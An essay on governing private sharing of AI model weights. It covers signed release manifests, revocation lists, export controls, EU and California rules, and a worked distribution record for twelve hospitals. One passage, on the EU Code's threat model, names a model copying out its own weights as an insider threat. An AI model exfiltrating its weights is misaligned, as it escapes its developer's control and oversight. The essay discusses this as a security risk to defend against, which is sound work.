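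*Responsibility follows control*, a dri.es post by the founder of the open-source website builder Drupal, argues that developers should be responsible for release decisions, and distributors for files' origin and integrity. This division suits what each can know, since a hosting site can on its own check a file's hash, but can't check a private agreement between the developer and the hospital unless one of them provides it.

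### Sending the authority's decision to the loader

A signed release manifest can supply the missing facts. It contains the usual list of hashes, along with the approved recipient, the permitted use and changes, and the dates on which the approval starts and ends. The process could work like this:

1. The release authority approves the hospital and fills in the manifest.
2. The authority signs the manifest with its own key. The team that trained the model signs the files with a different key, so it can't approve a release by itself.
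3. The hospital's loader verifies the hashes and both signatures.
4. The loader checks that it is running at the approved hospital. It can do this by sending a random number to the hospital's key system, which signs the number with a private key that the developer has already linked to the hospital.
5. The loader checks the dates and the revocation list, shows the permitted use to the operator, and opens the model.

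The fourth step is needed because the engineer could copy the manifest along with the weights. If he also copied the hospital's private key, the start-up would pass this check too. Keeping the key in hardware that never releases it would make copying it much harder. Co-developers also have to agree in advance whose key represents the release authority, since the loader can't settle a dispute between them.

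The loader can't check the use in the same way, because it has no data on what the hospital will do with the model's answers. It can only display the permitted use and record who accepted it.

Existing signing tools can include this kind of information. The documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, OpenSSF's signing software, describes a signed statement that contains the file hashes and a separate set of fields. Sigstore, the project whose file format OMS uses, supports a generic format for signed data that doesn't fit its standard types. Neither appears to define a standard way to express a release decision, so the developer and the hospital would have to agree on the fields and adapt the loader to read them.

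A derivative needs its own manifest. When the hospital quantises the model, it can sign a statement that gives the new hash, the hash of the original and the method it used. The loader can then check that the developer allowed the hospital to quantise the model and that the hospital signed the result. The loader still relies on the hospital's statement that the new file came from the original.

OMS does not handle such chains well yet. Maruseac explained that each signature file can hold only one kind of statement, so a model that has gone through many changes could need tens of files. His group plans to put all the statements into one file in version 2. One early proposal gave each statement its own line, but he warned that someone could delete a line.

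That weakness affects how a developer should withdraw an approval. If the developer adds a line that cancels the approval, a recipient can delete the line and keep using the model. A safer design is for the loader to refuse to open the model without a current approval, so that deleting a line can only remove permission.

### Revocation lists at an offline site

A signature stays valid even if the authority later withdraws its approval. *One Signature Certificates* (Santesson and Housley, 2026) proposes certificates that never expire and are never revoked, which makes it simpler to verify a signature many years later. Such a certificate would help prove who signed a model in 2026, but not whether the hospital's approval is still in force in 2030.

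The developer can give the approval an end date, publish a signed list of revoked approvals, or do both. Each entry on the list should identify the model and the recipient, so that the developer can withdraw one hospital's approval without affecting the others. Revoking the developer's signing key instead could disrupt every recipient of every model signed with that key.

At a site with no outside connection, someone has to carry in each new list. Suppose the site installs one on 1 January 2027 and every 90 days after that, and the developer prepares each list two days before the site installs it. The next installations are on 1 April and 30 June. If the developer revokes the approval on 29 March, the revocation takes effect three days later. If it revokes the approval on 31 March, the revocation misses the April list and takes effect on 30 June, 91 days later. If a revocation is equally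 likely at any time, the average delay is 47 days.

The site could also avoid a revocation by never installing another list. The loader can prevent this by rejecting any list more than 90 days old, but then the model won't open if the courier is a day late. A limit of 100 days allows for a late delivery, though it gives an uncooperative site ten more days. The loader should store the number of the latest list installed, so that nobody can reinstall an old one. As with a key lease, the loader also needs a clock that the site can't turn back.

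If the software checks the list only when it loads the model, a new list has no effect until the site restarts the model. The same limit applies to a key that the program needs only at start-up.

### How the person who controls the machine can remove the check

All of these rules depend on the loader, which runs on the recipient's computer. An administrator can edit the loader, change its settings or open the weights with a different program. For example, the person loading the model can turn off PyTorch's restricted loading and Keras's safe mode.

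Removing a signature is just as easy. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain that OMS keeps the signature in a separate file so that developers don't have to alter or repackage the model. As a result, the weights also work without the signature. The start-up could delete the release manifest and the signature, then load the stolen model with an ordinary program that checks for neither.

Encrypted weights on protected hardware are an exception, but an administrator who removes the check from unencrypted weights still has a working model.

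### Accidents and cooperative recipients

These checks may still be worth having because most recipients are not thieves. A hospital, for example, wants to know if a download is damaged or a file comes from an impostor. It may also want to stop a technician from opening last year's model after its approval has ended. Hospital staff have no reason to remove a check that protects them from these problems.

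Most of the licence conflicts that Jewitt, Li and colleagues found looked like mistakes, which supports this reply. A loader can show the permitted use to the person about to run the model. It can also keep a log for the developer's audits, and a recipient that deliberately turned off the check would find it hard to call a breach an accident.

A check that often rejects legitimate files will lose this cooperation. If the hospital has to wait a week for a new signature after each permitted change, its staff will be tempted to turn off the check and may forget to turn it back on. The developer can make this less likely by letting the hospital sign its own permitted derivatives.

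People may also trust the check too much. Digregorio and colleagues showed survey participants two nearly identical pieces of code for loading a Keras model. Their average comfort was 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off and 7.8 with it on, although the researchers had found ways around that mode. A developer could make a similar mistake by counting a release manifest as protection against theft. The developer should list load checks in the distribution record as a safeguard against error, and should not change the revocability entry or the estimate of uncontrolled copies because of them.

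## What existing rules ask developers to record, and a completed example

No rule requires a developer to write a distribution record, but laws and security guidance already cover some of its fields. The most detailed text is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of voluntary commitments that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that applies to the most advanced models on the EU market. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can also show compliance in other ways, and the European Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026.

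A company that signs the Code must state which attackers its security should stop. These must include insiders, such as disgruntled employees, people who cause accidental leaks and a model that copies out its own weights. They must also include an outside group with roughly the skills of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, several months to work, a budget of up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. A description this specific is more useful than "hackers" because the company can test its security by hiring a team with similar resources.

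The Code also calls for a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores the weights. The company's security duties last until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Giving a copy to a research partner doesn't end those duties, so the registry should presumably include the partner's servers. Another measure in the Code is an alert whenever someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage. The company won't get such alerts from a partner's machines unless the contract provides for them.

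A model is exempt from these security duties if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. A thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. However, the exemption depends only on capability, so it could cover a weak model whose weights might reveal patients' records.

Before putting a model on the market, a company has to send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable, how it decided to proceed, and what would undermine its reasoning. Sharing a model privately with research partners may not count as putting it on the market, in which case the report might not exist at that point.

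California's SB 53 is binding, and the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. Mayer Brown's list of required topics includes how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The developer must update the framework at least once a year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). But the framework describes general practice and has no entry for each recipient. It is also unclear whether privately shared weights still count as "unreleased".

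RAND has published a list of voluntary security controls for weights, including encryption, access by job role, a central inventory of models, and hashes and signatures to detect tampering. The controls cover how an organisation protects weights it holds, so they leave out most of what a developer needs to agree with a recipient.

| Field of the distribution record | EU Code (voluntary) | SB 53 (law) | RAND controls (advice) |
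|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the artefact | Model versions, and a registry of stored copies | Details of the model in a public report | Hashes, signatures and an inventory |
| Recipient and purpose | Expected uses, and security requirements for outside evaluators | Intended uses | Which job roles may have access |
| Permitted derivatives | Not covered | General restrictions on use only | Not covered |
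| Threat model | Specific attackers | Catastrophic risks, without a required list of attackers | Types of attack that each control addresses |
| Revocability | A commitment to withdraw or recall a model if necessary, but no entry for whether this is possible | Not covered | Not covered |
| Expected uncontrolled copies | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Incident response | Covered, with deadlines | Covered, with deadlines | Backups and fixes for security flaws only |
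| Approver | How the company decided, and who oversees risk | General governance practices | Not covered |

None of the three requires an estimate of how many copies will escape or a list of permitted derivatives. The US government has considered going further on licences. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* includes, among several possible policies, having an agency review and approve a model's licence before the developer releases the weights. A contract with the recipient still has to cover what the existing rules leave out.

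### US export control on weights

A developer that shares weights abroad also has to consider export law. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, added a control on the weights of the most advanced models. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that a developer would need a licence to send a model's weights to any country if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights, as well as closed models trained with less computing power than the most powerful published model. BIS did not think any existing model met the criteria for control yet.

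Under this rule, a developer with a large enough model would have needed a licence to give one foreign laboratory a private copy of the weights, but not to publish them for everyone. The rule could therefore have slowed careful sharing with a few partners without restricting publication, the least controlled kind of release.

BIS never enforced the control. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, it began to rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS formally rescinded it through a new rule in November 2026. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) confirms that this removes the controls on weights when the new rule is published in the Federal Register, expected on 19 November. The new rule's restrictions mainly concern advanced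 chips and the data centres that use them, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

The Commerce Department has also used a more direct method, telling a particular company by letter that it needs a licence. It sent Anthropic such a letter on 12 June 2026. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter covered access to Mythos and Fable by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models, its newest commercial ones, for everyone that day. A second letter two weeks later exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5.

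Mondaq calls it novel for the department to treat a model as something it can control under export law and to count access to a model as an export. Nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, so a developer that reads the published rules may still not know what applies to it.

Anthropic couldn't have complied in this way if foreign partners had already held the weights. A distribution record should therefore name a lawyer who checks for licence requirements before and regularly during the handover. The contract should also require each partner to stop using the weights if a licence becomes necessary.

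### Personal data in weights

European data protection law raises another problem, because a model can retain details of the people in its training data. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, published draft guidelines on anonymisation for consultation. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* explains that, under the draft, whether data is anonymous depends on what the people who obtain it could reasonably do with it, so the same data can be anonymous for one recipient and personal for another. Data can also become personal again if methods of identifying people improve.

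The paper, which develops a reply to the consultation, raises the open question of how a developer should allow for attacks invented after a release that nobody can withdraw. The developer could test the weights against a stronger attacker than it expects, though this may not cover a new method. It could also train the model with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one person's data can affect the model. That protection doesn't depend on the method of attack, but it makes the model less accurate.

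The developer should also record how sensitive its test was. A common test, membership inference, is used to infer whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the test wrongly flags one record in 1,000 and the developer runs it on 1,000 training records, one flag would be expected by chance. Two or more flags would appear in about 26% of such tests even if the model revealed nothing, so the test could easily miss a model that exposes one or two patients.

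### A completed record for 12 research partners

Suppose a US developer wants to lend a medical language model to 12 European university hospitals for six months so they can study how well it summarises X-ray reports. All names, dates and results in this draft record are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Artefact | Version 2.1 of the model, with 30 billion weights in 60 gigabytes of safetensors files. Each partner gets a copy with its own fingerprint. Annex A lists the hashes of all 12 copies. |
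| Recipients and purpose | The radiology research groups of Partners 1 to 12, whose legal names and server addresses are in Annex B. Research on past reports only, with no use in patient care. |
| Period | 1 February to 31 July 2027. |
| Permitted derivatives | Quantised copies, and fine-tunes and adapters trained on the partner's own reports with names removed. No merging, distillation or weakening of refusals. The partner records the hash of every derivative. |
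| Onward sharing | None, including to affiliates, contractors and cloud hosts. No more than four named people at each partner may copy the files. |
| Storage | Encrypted disks on the partner's own servers. Eleven partners exclude these disks from backups. Partner 9 backs up its whole server every night, keeps each backup for 12 months and can't delete single files from it. |
| Assumed attackers | Any of the 48 people who may copy the files, and an outside group of ten professionals with several months and €1 million. The security measures are not designed to stop a national intelligence service. |
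| Harm from a leak | After specialists retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, it did no better than existing open models on tests of biological and cyber misuse. |
| Personal data | The training data contains no patient records. The partners' fine-tunes may reveal details of the reports used, so each partner tests its own and records the smallest leak the test could detect. |
| Export | The developer's lawyer, Tomasz Wrona, found no US licence requirement on 11 January 2027 and will check again every month. Partners must stop using the model within 24 hours if he tells them that one applies. |
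| Revocability | The developer can't switch off any copy. It can refuse updates, and the contract lets it demand that a partner stop using the model within 24 hours and delete it within seven days. |
| Expected uncontrolled copies | A 22% chance of at least one leak, if each partner has an independent 2% chance over the six months. No upper limit on copies after a leak. |
| Deletion | A signed certificate from each partner by 6 August 2027 that lists every device, backup and derivative. It is evidence of what the partner deleted, but not proof that no other copy exists. |
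| Incident response | The partner calls Anil Deshmukh, the security lead, or his deputy, Judith Pell, within 24 hours of suspecting a leak. Deshmukh tests any suspect copy within a day of obtaining it. Pell warns the other partners and contacts hosting sites within 48 hours of the call. Wrona decides within the same 48 hours which authorities to notify. |
| Reopening the decision | A confirmed leak, a move to different servers, or a new attack that extracts training data from similar models. |
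| Approver | Karin Holt, the chief risk officer. She reports to the board's risk committee and has no role in the project, its budget or sales. |

Holt's position follows the Code, which lets a company meet its duty to define responsibilities partly by giving risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The entry on reopening the decision adapts the Code's requirement that companies state the foreseeable conditions that would undermine their reasons for going ahead. Writing these conditions down in January makes it harder for the developer to dismiss them in May, when the partners are halfway through their research.

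### The entry that should stop the release

Holt should not sign this draft, because the storage entry contradicts the deletion entry. Partner 9 could back up the model as late as 31 July 2027 and keep that backup until July 2028, so it couldn't honestly certify on 6 August that it had deleted everything.

The simplest solution is for Partner 9 to exclude the model from its backups too. RAND advises organisations to back up weights regularly, which makes sense for a developer that could lose its only copy. A borrower doesn't need a backup, because it can ask the developer for the files again.

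If the hospital can't change its backup system, it could make sure the backups contain only encrypted weights and keep the key somewhere else. Destroying the key in August would make those backups unreadable, unless someone had copied the key. If the hospital can't do this either, the developer could let Partner 9 use a hosted version. The chance of a leak among the other 11 partners would then be about 20%.

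Holt also has to decide whether a 22% chance of a leak is acceptable. It may be here, because people can already download models that are just as useful for biological and cyber misuse. If the retrained model had given serious new help with biological weapons, she should refuse to share the weights with any of the 12 partners, and the developer should offer hosted access instead. Cutting the list to five partners would still leave a 9.6% chance of a leak, and even one partner would leave 2%.

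If a partner's fine-tune leaked, it might also reveal something about patients, even after the hospital removed their names. The misuse tests don't measure this risk, so Holt should ask each partner to show that its own data protection staff have approved the fine-tuning.

### Whether the record is just paperwork

A developer could fill in every field and still be careless. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the California law on related grounds. It prefers the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature had passed, which required companies to have reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The group argued that this would provide recourse against companies that failed to protect the public. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB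 53* notes that developers may also redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, which limits what outsiders can check.

The objection applies even more strongly to a private record, because the project team could choose 2% for each partner to reach a total that Holt is likely to accept, and nobody outside the company would know. Written requirements can also fail when people don't follow them, as happened with the safety test that Microsoft required for WizardLM-2.

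The developer can reduce this problem by making the handover depend on the record. For example, someone outside the project team could hold the decryption keys and send them only after Holt has signed. A project team that skipped the record could then hand over only encrypted files.

An auditor can also check many of the entries. Before the handover, she can recompute the hashes, inspect each partner's backup settings, and compare the four people named at each partner with those who have access to the server. She can confirm whom Holt reports to, and call Deshmukh at 2 a.m. on a Sunday to see whether anyone answers.

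Some checks have to wait until the partners have the model. The auditor can compare each deletion certificate with the partner's log of copies. If the log shows five copies and the certificate lists four, someone has to explain the difference. This comparison won't reveal a copy that an administrator made without logging it. But naming the signatory on the certificate gives that person a reason to check carefully before signing, and gives the developer a clearer claim if the statement is false.

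The leak estimate is the hardest entry to check. If no leak appears by August, that is consistent with a 22% risk and with a much lower one. Even if the 22% figure is right, ten such handovers would have about an 8% chance of producing no leak. The developer might also never discover a leak that stays private.

Holt should therefore ask whether her decision would change if each partner's risk were 0.5% (6% in total) or 5% (46% in total). If she would approve the release at all three figures, the uncertainty matters little. If she would refuse at 5%, her approval depends on a guess, and she should ask for stronger evidence about the partners' security or offer them hosted access.
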